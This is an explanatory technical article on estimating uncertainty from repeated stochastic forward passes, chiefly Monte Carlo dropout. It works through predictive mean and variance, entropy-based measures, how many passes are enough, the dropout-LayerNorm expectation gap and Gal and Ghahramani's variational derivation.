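# Uncertainty estimates from repeated stochastic forward passes: predictive variance and negative log-likelihood

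## What is a stochastic forward pass, and why repeat it?

A stochastic forward pass is one run of a neural network on an input with part of the computation left to chance, such as which of the network's internal units are active. Repeated runs on the same input give somewhat different outputs. Researchers average these outputs to get a prediction and use their spread to estimate its uncertainty. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) proposed the best-known version, which uses dropout, a common training technique, and needs no change to a network already trained with it. The usual score for the resulting predictions is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the model gave to the true answer. A lower NLL is better.

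### Networks and forward passes

A neural network is a function that takes an input $x$, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns an output $f(x, w)$. The weights $w$ are adjustable numbers that determine what the function computes. The computation runs in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. One popular choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A forward pass is one computation through all the layers, from input to output. Training is the search for weights that bring the outputs close to the known answers in a set of examples.

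In regression the output is a quantity, for instance a patient's blood pressure. In classification the last layer produces one raw score $v_k$ for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(v_k)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j)}$$

Two classes with scores of 3 and 1 get probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. An ordinary forward pass returns the same numbers every time if the weights and input are fixed.

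### Dropout, in training and afterwards

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a large network trained on few examples to fit them closely but do badly on new ones. Each time the network saw a training example, each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) was left out with probability 0.5. This kept training from producing units that help only when several specific others are present. On the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, the best earlier result for a plain network without extra tricks was 160 errors. Dropout combined with a cap on the size of the weights reduced this to about 130, and randomly deleting 20% of the input pixels as well reduced it to about 110.

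A network with $N$ hidden units contains $2^N$ smaller networks, one for each choice of which units stay on, and all of them share the same weights. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) call these "thinned" networks in *Dropout*. Dropout training samples a new one at every step, which is why Hinton and colleagues described it as a way to average a huge number of models with little computation.

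Practitioners normally turn dropout off after training. Hinton and colleagues ran a single "mean network" with every unit on and the outgoing weights halved, because twice as many units were now active. They found that it performed about as well as an average over many thinned networks. The *Dropout* layer in the PyTorch software library instead makes the correction during training, by multiplying the surviving values by $1/(1-p)$, where the dropout rate $p$ is the probability that a unit is off in a given pass. In evaluation mode, the layer leaves every value unchanged. Gal and Ghahramani use $p$ for the probability that a unit stays on, so a value of $p$ copied from one convention to the other is wrong unless it is 0.5.

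Suppose a network's output is the sum of contributions from four hidden units, 3, 1, −2 and 4. With all four on, the output is 6. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 turns off each unit with probability 0.5 and doubles the contributions of the rest. If a pass turns off the second and fourth units, the output is 2 × (3 − 2) = 2. If it turns off only the third, the output is 2 × (3 + 1 + 4) = 16. The outputs from the 16 possible masks (patterns of units on and off) range from −4 to 16 and average exactly 6. In a deeper network, nonlinear layers can make the average of many passes differ from the output with dropout off.

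Monte Carlo (MC) dropout is Gal and Ghahramani's name for leaving dropout on at test time. The user samples a fresh mask, runs the network, records the output and repeats this $T$ times. The average of the $T$ outputs is the predictive mean. The passes are independent, so they can run in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots, but judged that as few as 10 gave a reasonable estimate. The method requires a network trained with dropout, and many current networks were not. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, note that developers leave dropout out of large language models because training on the data only once causes little overfitting. The smaller language models that Liu and colleagues trained also did better without it.

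### Why one output is not enough

A classifier returns probabilities after a single pass, but they don't include the uncertainty about the function itself. Gal and Ghahramani illustrate this with a sketch of an idealised two-class problem. The training data lie in a band in the middle of the horizontal axis. A solid line shows the raw score that the trained network assigns to each input, and it continues beyond the data in both directions. At a point $x^*$ far outside the band, the score is so large that softmax turns it into a probability of 1 for class 1. A shaded area around the line represents the uncertainty about the function. Passing the whole shaded area through softmax, instead of only the line, gives a range of probabilities at $x^*$.

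The sketch only illustrates the mechanism. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a proof. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As almost any input is scaled up by a larger and larger factor, it eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from then on each score changes linearly with the factor. Unless two classes share the same slopes, the gap between the leading score and the others grows without limit, and the leading probability tends to 1. With two classes, a lead of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995.

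The theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. For images, the evidence is empirical. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two test photographs that EfficientNet, an image classifier, misclassified as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% probability and "stone wall" with 88%.

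Repeating the pass does not by itself solve this problem. A ReLU network with some of its units removed is still a ReLU network, so the theorem applies to each pass under the same mild condition. Very far from the data, nearly every pass will therefore give some class a probability close to 1, and the average will be moderate only if different masks favour different classes.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

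Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and more data cannot reduce it. Watching earlier flips of a fair coin, for example, doesn't help anyone predict the next one. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili is as unsure of the answer as of a coin flip, but can find it in a dictionary.

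The two kinds of uncertainty often occur together. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates this with an unfamiliar coin that may be biased. A thousand flips would give a close estimate of the bias, but the next flip would be as random as before.

This difference matters for repeated passes because averaging them can hide it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a person who knows for certain that a coin is fair with one who thinks every possible bias is equally likely. Both give heads a probability of one half. Similarly, a network might give "cat" a probability of 0.5 in every pass on one photograph. On another, it might give "cat" a probability near 0 in half the passes and near 1 in the rest. The predictive means are identical, but the predictions vary between passes only for the second photograph.

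The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the chosen model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when only one feature is measured, so some cases look irreducibly uncertain. Adding a second feature separates the classes and removes that uncertainty, but the model then needs more data to fit. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) make the same point in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* with a die, whose roll is predictable in principle given enough microscopic information. They note radioactive decay as an exception, because in standard quantum mechanics no richer model makes it predictable.

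Researchers disagree on how to define aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) traces several competing formulas for each term that conflate different quantities. According to *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), the same simple example can have maximal epistemic uncertainty under one definition and minimal under another. A number labeled "epistemic" therefore means little unless the reader knows which formula and model produced it.

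### The posterior, and other things to sample

Bayesian statistics gives epistemic uncertainty a mathematical form. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution $p(w)$ over the weights before any data come in, and updates it with the training data $D$:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\, p(w)$$

The result is the posterior, the distribution over the weights once the training data have been taken into account. If the data pin the weights down, the posterior is narrow; if many different settings explain the data about equally well, it is broad. A Bayesian prediction averages over all the settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

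$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of realistic size, so practitioners draw weights at random from an approximation to the posterior, run a forward pass with each draw and average the results. Gal and Ghahramani claim on theoretical grounds that a random dropout mask amounts to such a draw.

Dropout is only one way to make the draws. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys several others that sample the weights directly. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the posterior, often a separate Gaussian for each weight, which doubles the number of values to learn. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves through the space of weights step by step and comes closer to the true posterior, but it takes much more computation. Other methods fit a Gaussian to the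 weights reached late in training, or center one on the final weights, whose width depends on how sharply the loss curves there.

Test-time augmentation randomises the input instead of the network, by cropping, flipping or otherwise perturbing an image slightly before each pass. The scatter in the outputs then measures their sensitivity to those perturbations, and this sensitivity may not match uncertainty about the weights.

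A deep ensemble consists of several networks, commonly five, that start from different random weights and train independently. Once trained, each network gives the same answer every time it runs on the same input, so the randomness comes entirely from training. The predictions are then combined in the same way as those from MC dropout. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026), a guide for medical signals, uses identical formulas for the mean and variance in both cases. The practical difference is that an ensemble of five needs five training runs, while MC dropout needs one.

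### Calibration, and what the estimates are for

Calibration is the agreement between stated uncertainty and the observed frequency or size of error. When a calibrated classifier gives a prediction a probability of 0.8, that prediction is correct about 80% of the time. For regression, Harris and colleagues group predictions with similar variances and compare each group's average variance with its average squared error. In their clinical example, a doctor will give a drug if some measured quantity exceeds a limit, and the whole uncertainty bar, labelled 95%, lies above that limit. If the bar really has only an 80% chance of containing the true value, the doctor treats the patient with more confidence than the evidence supports.

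Calibration is a property of groups of predictions and does not make any individual prediction informative. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

The most direct use of the estimates is to decide which cases a person should see. Gal and Ghahramani mention a system that monitors a nuclear power plant and a post office that sorts letters by zip code, where a clerk could read the doubtful ones. For this purpose, it may not matter why a prediction is uncertain.

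It does matter in active learning, where the aim is to choose which unlabelled examples a human should label. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that choosing by total uncertainty directs effort to inherently noisy examples, whose noise no label will clear up. Gal and Ghahramani give an example where they suggest asking an annotator for a label. They rotated an image of the digit 1 in 12 steps and ran 100 passes at each step through a network trained on MNIST. The predicted class changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7, and around the middle of the sequence the probabilities from individual passes could cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

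Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, can also use this randomness. The program has to choose between actions that have brought rewards before and actions it has hardly tried. The epsilon-greedy rule takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one otherwise. Thompson sampling instead draws one plausible model and acts on it, so it explores most where the plausible models differ. With dropout, this takes one stochastic pass per decision. In Gal and Ghahramani's test, a simulated agent moved around a two-dimensional world collecting red circles and avoiding green ones. After an initial period of random moves, Thompson sampling reached an average reward above 1 within 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for epsilon-greedy. Thompson sampling also seemed to stop improving after about 1,000 batches, because it kept sampling while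 epsilon-greedy had stopped exploring. The test used one small environment, and it is better evidence about the speed of early learning than about the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

All of these uses depend on how much the passes disagree on a given input and how well their combined distribution predicts the truth.

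## How do repeated passes give a mean and a variance?

For a network that predicts a number, the whole calculation is an average and a variance. MC dropout, as Gal and Ghahramani proposed it, takes four steps once the network is trained:

1. Keep the dropout layers on and switch every other layer to its test-time behaviour.
2. Run the input $x$ through the network $T$ times and average the outputs $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_T$ to get the predictive mean.
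3. Average the squared distances between the outputs and that mean to get the spread.
4. Add the noise variance $\sigma^2$, which is the variance the model assigns to the data themselves, to get the predictive variance.

In symbols, the predictive mean $\bar{y}$ and the spread $s^2$ are

$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\hat{y}_t-\bar{y}\right)^2$$

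and the predictive variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) \approx s^2 + \sigma^2$$

Gal and Ghahramani use a single constant for $\sigma^2$, which their theory ties to the training settings.

The first step, turning dropout on, is easy to get wrong in networks that also contain batch normalisation, a layer that rescales values using their average and variance. During training, the layer computes these from the current batch of inputs, and afterwards it uses stored values. Switching the whole network back to training mode turns dropout on, but it also makes the output for one input depend on the other inputs in its batch.

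### A worked example

Suppose five passes on one input return 2.1, 1.8, 2.4, 2.0 and 2.2. They add up to 10.5, so the predictive mean is 2.1. The differences from the mean are 0, −0.3, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1, and their squares add up to 0.20. Dividing by 5 gives a variance across passes of 0.04. If the noise variance is 0.09, the predictive variance is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13.

The spread measures uncertainty about the function's value at this input, while the predictive variance measures uncertainty about a new measurement. Their square roots are 0.2 and 0.36, so a band of two standard deviations around the mean runs from 1.7 to 2.5 for the spread and from about 1.4 to 2.8 for the predictive variance. Even if the model is perfect, too many real measurements will fall outside the narrower band.

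The term "predictive variance" has more than one meaning in the literature. *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) and *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) both use it for the spread alone, which in the example would be 0.04 instead of 0.13.

The papers also differ slightly in the divisor. *Stochastic Nonlinearities* divides by $T$, as above, while *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout* divides by $T-1$, which makes the estimate unbiased and gives 0.05 in the example. The outputs of a few passes lie closer to their own average than to the average over all possible masks, so dividing by $T$ gives, on average, only $(T-1)/T$ of the true variance. The shortfall is 20% for five passes and 1% for a hundred. By default, PyTorch's variance function divides by $T-1$, while the one in NumPy, another common library, divides by $T$.

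If the network predicts several numbers, each has its own mean and variance. Gal and Ghahramani's full formula gives a matrix that also shows how the outputs vary together, for instance whether passes that predict a higher temperature also predict a higher pressure.

A mean and a variance do not describe the shape of the distribution. If half the passes return 1.0 and the other half return 3.2, the mean is again 2.1, though no pass returned a value close to that. Gal and Ghahramani expect the distribution to have many peaks and describe the mean and variance as only a glimpse of it.

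### Noise that differs from input to input

Adding the noise variance to the spread follows from the law of total variance. Let $w$ stand for the weights that a particular mask leaves in use. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid w)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid w]\big)$$

The first term is the variance that remains when the weights are known, averaged over the possible weights. The second is the variance of the prediction as the weights change. Ting (2026), in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, illustrates the law with the masses of stars. Stars of the same luminosity differ somewhat in mass because their ages and chemical compositions differ, and the average mass also changes with luminosity. The total variance in mass is the sum of these two effects.

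The proof splits the distance from $y$ to the overall mean into the distance from $y$ to the mean for the given $w$ and the distance from that mean to the overall mean. Squaring the sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term. For any fixed $w$, the second part is constant and the first averages to zero, so the cross term also averages to zero. The proof does not require a normal distribution.

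A constant $\sigma^2$ implies that the data are equally noisy everywhere, which is often false. A network that estimates distances from photographs may face much more noise in some parts of an image than in others. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, combined dropout with networks that learn the noise from the input. Such a network has two outputs, so pass $t$ returns both a prediction $\hat{y}_t$ and a noise variance $\sigma_t^2$. The law of total variance then gives

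$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_t^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\hat{y}_t-\bar{y}\right)^2$$

Gillis and Trappenberg give the same formula for deep ensembles, with networks in place of passes. The first term estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the second estimates epistemic uncertainty. If the five passes in the example also return noise variances of 0.05, 0.12, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.09, their average is 0.09 and the predictive variance is 0.13, as before. The first term would be larger for a noisier input, whether or not the predictions varied more between passes.

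Networks often output the logarithm of the noise variance, because a variance must be positive and a logarithm can take any value. Each logarithm must then be exponentiated before averaging. Noise variances of 0.01 and 0.25 average 0.13, but averaging their logarithms and exponentiating the result gives 0.05.

### Measures for classification

A classifier returns a probability for each class in every pass. Write $p_{t,k}$ for the probability of class $k$ in pass $t$. The mean probability and its variance have the same form as before:

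$$\bar{p}_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_{t,k}, \qquad v_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(p_{t,k}-\bar{p}_k\right)^2$$

Each class has its own variance, so when there are more than two classes, the user must either choose one variance, such as the predicted class's, or combine them.

In *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) apply these formulas to telescope images, where a network must separate real events such as supernovae from artefacts. They also pool the passes of two networks trained side by side from different random starts. By the law of total variance, the pooled variance is the average of the two networks' variances plus the variance between their means. If one network has a mean of 0.9 and the other 0.7, and each has a variance of 0.01, the pooled variance is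 0.02, half of which comes from the difference between the means.

Two other measures use entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the mean probabilities:

$$H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_{k}\bar{p}_k\log_2\bar{p}_k$$

Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual passes:

$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t)$$

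With base-2 logarithms, predictive entropy and mutual information are both in bits, and with two classes neither can exceed 1. Predictive entropy is high when individual passes are undecided or when different passes favour different classes. Mutual information includes only the part that comes from differences between passes, so researchers use it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The table gives all the measures for a classifier that decides whether a photograph shows a cat.

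| Probability of "cat" in the passes | Mean | Variance | Predictive entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every pass | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 in half, 0.7 in half | 0.5 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 0 in half, 1 in half | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.98 in half, 1 in half | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 99 of 100 passes, 0 in the other | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

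Predictive entropy is the same in the first three rows, although the passes range from complete agreement to complete disagreement. The variance and the mutual information differ across these rows.

The second row illustrates a criticism by Wimmer and colleagues, which Gillis and Trappenberg summarise. Half the passes give "cat" a probability above 50% and half give it one below, yet the mutual information is only 0.12 bits, because each pass is itself uncertain. Schweighofer and colleagues proposed comparing the passes in pairs using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Averaged over all pairs, it is 0.24 bits here, but it becomes infinite if one pass gives zero probability to a class that another pass gives a nonzero probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure with an upper limit, avoids this but responds less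 strongly to disagreement. Both measures compare every pair of passes, so 100 passes require 10,000 comparisons if the calculation runs through every combination.

Gillis and Trappenberg note that averaging the raw scores instead of the probabilities changes the resulting confidence. Two passes with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99 have a mean probability of about 0.75, but averaging their raw scores before applying softmax gives 0.91.

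### Why confident mistakes show little spread

The variance of a class probability has a ceiling that depends only on the mean. Write $m$ for the mean probability of one class, $p_t$ for its probability in pass $t$ and $v$ for the variance. Each $p_t$ lies between 0 and 1, so its square is never larger than $p_t$ itself, and the average of the squares cannot exceed $m$. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the mean. Therefore

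$$v = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^2 - m^2 \;\le\; m - m^2 = m(1-m)$$

The two sides are equal only if every pass returns exactly 0 or 1, as in the third and fifth rows of the table.

The law of total variance leads to the same bound and explains the gap between the two sides. Let the label be 1 if the photograph shows a cat and 0 otherwise. Within one pass, the variance of that label is $p_t(1-p_t)$. Over all passes it is

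$$m(1-m) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t(1-p_t) + v$$

The left side corresponds to the predictive variance in regression. Classification needs no separate noise variance because the probabilities from each pass already contain the noise.

Because of this ceiling, a confident wrong answer can have a lower variance than a correct one. A wrong answer with a mean probability of 0.99 has a variance of at most 0.0099, whatever caused the mistake, while a correct answer with a mean of 0.7 can have a variance of up to 0.21. The entropy measures have a similar limit. With two classes, a mean of 0.99 fixes the predictive entropy at 0.08 bits, and the mutual information cannot be larger than that. None of these measures can distinguish passes that agree on a wrong answer from passes that agree on a right one.

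The spread can still be useful for confident predictions because it can vary below the bound. The last two rows of the table have the same mean, but one variance is about a hundred times the other. A user could rank confident predictions against each other by spread. But a single spread threshold for all predictions will mostly pick out those with middling probabilities, which the mean alone would also identify.

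### How many passes are enough

The $T$ passes use a random sample of the possible masks, so another $T$ passes would give a slightly different mean and variance. In a tiny network, we can compute the exact values by going through every mask. The four hidden units from the earlier example, which contribute 3, 1, −2 and 4, have 16 possible masks. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the exact mean is 6 and the exact variance is 30. A layer of 50 units has about $10^{15}$ masks, so sampling is the only practical option.

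Ting derives the error of the mean for repeated measurements of a star's brightness, and the same rule applies to repeated passes. The variance of a sum of $T$ independent values is $T$ times the variance of one value. Dividing the sum by $T$ divides its variance by $T^2$, so the variance of the average is $1/T$ times that of a single value. The standard error is the square root of the average's variance, which equals the standard deviation between passes divided by $\sqrt{T}$. In the five-pass example, the unbiased variance is 0.05, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.05/5} = 0.1$.

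The standard error measures how precisely the passes estimate the average over masks, not how uncertain the model is. With more passes, the standard error shrinks towards zero, but the spread of the predictions approaches a fixed value. Reporting the standard error as the model's uncertainty would therefore make any network look certain if it were run enough times.

The spread has a sampling error of its own. If the outputs are roughly normal, the unbiased estimate of the variance has a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/(T-1)}$. Taking a square root halves a small relative error, so the estimated standard deviation is off by about

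$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(T-1)}}$$

| Passes | Standard error of the mean, relative to the standard deviation between passes | Relative error of the estimated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 35% |
| 10 | 32% | 24% |
| 30 | 18% | 13% |
| 100 | 10% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 2% |

The ten passes that Gal and Ghahramani found reasonable therefore leave an error of about 25% in the width of the band. That is good enough to see where a model is uncertain, but too rough to compare two inputs with similar spreads. The thousand passes used for their smooth plots reduce the error to about 2%.

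The mean usually stabilizes after fewer passes than the variance. After five passes in the example, the mean's standard error is 0.1, about 5% of its value of 2.1, while the standard deviation is uncertain by about 35%. *Surrogate Modelling of Proton Dose with Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports this pattern for networks that predict how far a proton beam travels and how it deposits its dose. A few passes gave stable means, and further passes mainly reduced noise in the variance.

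If the noise variance is large, errors in the spread matter less. With ten passes, the estimated spread in the example would be off by almost half, or about 0.02. The predictive variance is 0.13, so the predictive standard deviation would be off by only about 7%.

The normal assumption can fail badly for class probabilities. Suppose 99% of masks give a probability near 1 and 1% give one near 0. Ten passes miss the rare masks 90% of the time, and the estimated spread is then close to zero. Even a hundred passes miss them 37% of the time. *Stochastic Nonlinearities* proves that the error of the estimated variance still falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$ whenever the outputs stay within fixed limits, as probabilities do, but the error may start out large for a particular network.

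Researchers therefore often choose $T$ by trying different values. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a comparison of methods for two-class problems, used 200 passes and found no significant difference with 50 or 500. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), on a type of brain tumour, reports a more systematic search, varying the number of passes from 10 to 100 in steps of 10 and the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.6. Its criterion for enough passes was that adding more changed the average uncertainty estimates little. This criterion can be too lenient for individual patients, because sampling errors largely cancel in an average over many patients. The average can be stable while the estimate for each patient is still off by 20% or more. Someone who wants to act on single cases could run two separate sets of passes and compare the results case by case.

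Users don't have to fix $T$ in advance. *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout* uses an updating formula that adds new passes to an existing mean and variance without starting again, so they can stop once the estimate for an input is steady enough. The position of the dropout layers also affects the amount of computation. If dropout acts only just before the last layer, the earlier layers give the same result in each pass and need to run only once. However, according to Gillis and Trappenberg, Brosse and colleagues found that last-layer dropout improved on a single softmax output but recovered only part of the benefit of dropout throughout the network.

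### Why the average differs from one pass with dropout off

Running the network once with dropout off takes much less computation than averaging many passes, and for a purely linear network both give the same prediction. A single ReLU unit can make the two differ. If the unit receives 3 from one unit and −2 from another, its output with dropout off is 1. At a dropout rate of 0.5, with the kept inputs doubled to compensate, the four equally likely masks give sums of 0, 6, −4 and 2. ReLU turns these into 0, 6, 0 and 2, which average 2.

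In large networks such differences often partly cancel, and Hinton and colleagues found that the network with every unit on did about as well as the average over passes. Gal and Ghahramani got a lower root mean squared error (RMSE) in their regression tests when they averaged passes, but they give no figure for that comparison.

The differences do not cancel when dropout comes directly before layer normalisation (LayerNorm), a common arrangement that Ellmen, Errington and colleagues (2026) studied in *Correcting the Dropout-LayerNorm Expectation Gap Improves Protein Structure Models*. LayerNorm takes all the values that represent one item, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Dropout leaves each value unchanged on average but makes the values more variable. If they have a mean of zero and each one survives with probability $q$, dropout multiplies their variance by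 about $1/q$. LayerNorm then divides by a larger standard deviation, so its average output is about $\sqrt{q}$ times what it would be without dropout. When dropout is turned off, the later layers therefore receive larger values than they did in training.

Ellmen and colleagues give a toy example with eight values, four equal to 1 and four equal to −1. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the values that are kept become 2 or −2, and the variance roughly doubles. After LayerNorm, the average over repeated passes is about 0.71 times the original values.

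They then measured the effect in ABodyBuilder3, a network that predicts the 3D shape of antibodies. It places the parts of the protein in eight rounds of moves, and the layer that sets the length of each move comes directly after LayerNorm. The dropout rate was 0.1, so the theory predicts that moves will be about 5.4% too long with dropout off. On 34 test structures, the first-round moves with dropout off were 5.6% longer than the average over 100 passes with dropout on. A correction factor applied after LayerNorm reduced the gap to 0.1%.

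A single pass with dropout on gave more accurate structures than the usual pass with dropout off, because the added noise did less harm than the systematic error from turning dropout off. Averaging the predicted positions over more passes improved accuracy further, until the gains levelled off at about 30 passes. The correction factor reached about the same accuracy as averaging in a single pass and reduced the error of ABodyBuilder3 by 13.3%.

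Ellmen and colleagues report gains in all ten models they tested, but many were much smaller. ESMFold and OpenFold, two general protein models, improved by less than 1% on nanobodies, a small type of antibody. For QuickBind, which predicts how small molecules attach to proteins, the gain on the full benchmark was 0.4% and was not statistically significant. Almost all the tests involved antibodies or nanobodies, so the size of the effect on other proteins is still unclear.

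The correction also improved a separate confidence score that some of these models produce in an ordinary pass. For FlashABB, another antibody model, the rank correlation between this score and the actual error strengthened from −0.20 to −0.40. Ellmen and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation to distortion in the score's input when dropout is off.

Users of MC dropout might report the output with dropout off and take only the spread from the repeated passes. In a network with this arrangement of layers, the resulting error bar is centred on the wrong value. The correction factor corrects the centre in a single pass, but estimating the spread still requires repeated passes.

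Most modern language models avoid the problem because they use residual connections, which add the output of each dropout layer to an undisturbed copy of the earlier values. Under Ellmen and colleagues' formula, a dropout rate of 0.1 shrinks the average by only 1.4% if the part that passes through dropout accounts for a quarter of the variance. A few experiments on small models supported this at that rate. Ellmen and colleagues caution that the gap could still matter at higher rates, or in larger models where small errors accumulate from layer to layer.

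## Why should disagreement between passes show what a model does not know?

The spread measures how much a network's output changes when different units are off. The user decides how many units to turn off, so a large spread does not by itself mean that the model lacks knowledge. Gal and Ghahramani connected the two by arguing that dropout training fits an approximation to the posterior and that each random mask is a draw from that approximation. If so, the passes should disagree most where many different functions fit the training data.

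### From random masks to a posterior

The argument uses variational inference, which adjusts a simpler distribution $q(w)$ until it is as close to the posterior as possible. Gal and Ghahramani build $q$ out of masks. In each layer they take a matrix of ordinary numbers $M$ and set its columns to zero at random:

$$W = M\,\mathrm{diag}(z), \qquad z_j = 1 \text{ with probability } p, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

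Here $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit, so the dropout rate is $r = 1-p$. Each column of $M$ holds the weights that multiply one unit's value, so zeroing the column has the same effect as turning off the unit. Dropping units at random therefore makes the weights random. Gal's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), works through this step line by line.

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $q$ to the posterior. For $N$ training examples it splits into three terms:

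$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y_n\mid x_n,w)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big) + \log p(D)$$

The first term, the negative expected log-likelihood, falls as the masked networks fit the data better on average. The second term grows as $q$ moves away from the prior $p(w)$, which discourages overfitting. The last term does not depend on $q$, so it does not affect training.

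Ordinary dropout training approximately minimises the sum of these two terms. Suppose the noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$ and precision $\tau = 1/\sigma^2$. The negative log-likelihood for one example and one mask is then $\frac{\tau}{2}(y_n-\hat{y}_n)^2$ plus a constant. There are too many masks to average over, but sampling one fresh mask for each example gives an unbiased estimate of the average. Apart from the constant and the factor $\tau/2$, this estimate is the squared error under a random mask, which dropout training uses.

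The KL term becomes weight decay, a penalty equal to a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. If the prior on each weight is normal with mean zero and variance $1/l^2$, the negative log prior is $l^2/2$ times the sum of the squared weights, plus a constant. Each column survives with probability $p$, so the average over masks is $\frac{p\,l^2}{2}\|M\|^2$, where $\|M\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $M$. The rest of the KL term depends on the dropout rate but not on $M$, so it doesn't affect training while the rate is fixed.

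Dividing everything by $N\tau$ leaves

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(y_n-\hat{y}_n)^2 + \frac{p\,l^2}{2N\tau}\,\|M\|^2$$

Dropout training with weight decay minimises the same expression with $\lambda$ in place of the fraction before $\|M\|^2$. The two match if

$$\tau = \frac{p\,l^2}{2N\lambda}$$

Gal concludes that a network already trained with dropout is a Bayesian neural network, even if its makers did not intend it to be one. The argument also applies to classification, with the negative log-probability of the correct class replacing the squared error and $\tau$ set to 1.

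The original paper states the result for a deep Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to functions instead of weights. Approximating that model with a finite number of hidden units gives a network with random weights, and the rest of the derivation is the same as above.

### The precision identity in practice

The identity links the noise variance to the probability $p$ of keeping a unit, the number of training examples $N$, the weight decay $\lambda$ and the length-scale $l$. The first three are familiar from training. The length-scale expresses a belief about how quickly the function changes with its input. A long length-scale means small weights and a smooth function. The length-scale has the same units as the input, so multiplying all inputs by 100 and raising $l$ from 1 to 100 leaves the outputs unchanged.

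With $p = 0.9$, $l = 1$, $N = 1{,}000$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, the precision is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and the noise variance is about 0.22. This calculation does not use the network's actual errors. Doubling either the weight decay $\lambda$ or the amount of data $N$ doubles the noise variance if the other stays the same, and halving the length-scale $l$ quadruples it. Few users have a firm belief about $l$, so they need a way to check the result. *Deep Insights*, a later chapter of Gal's thesis, suggests choosing the length-scale, precision and dropout rate by how well the model predicts held-out data.

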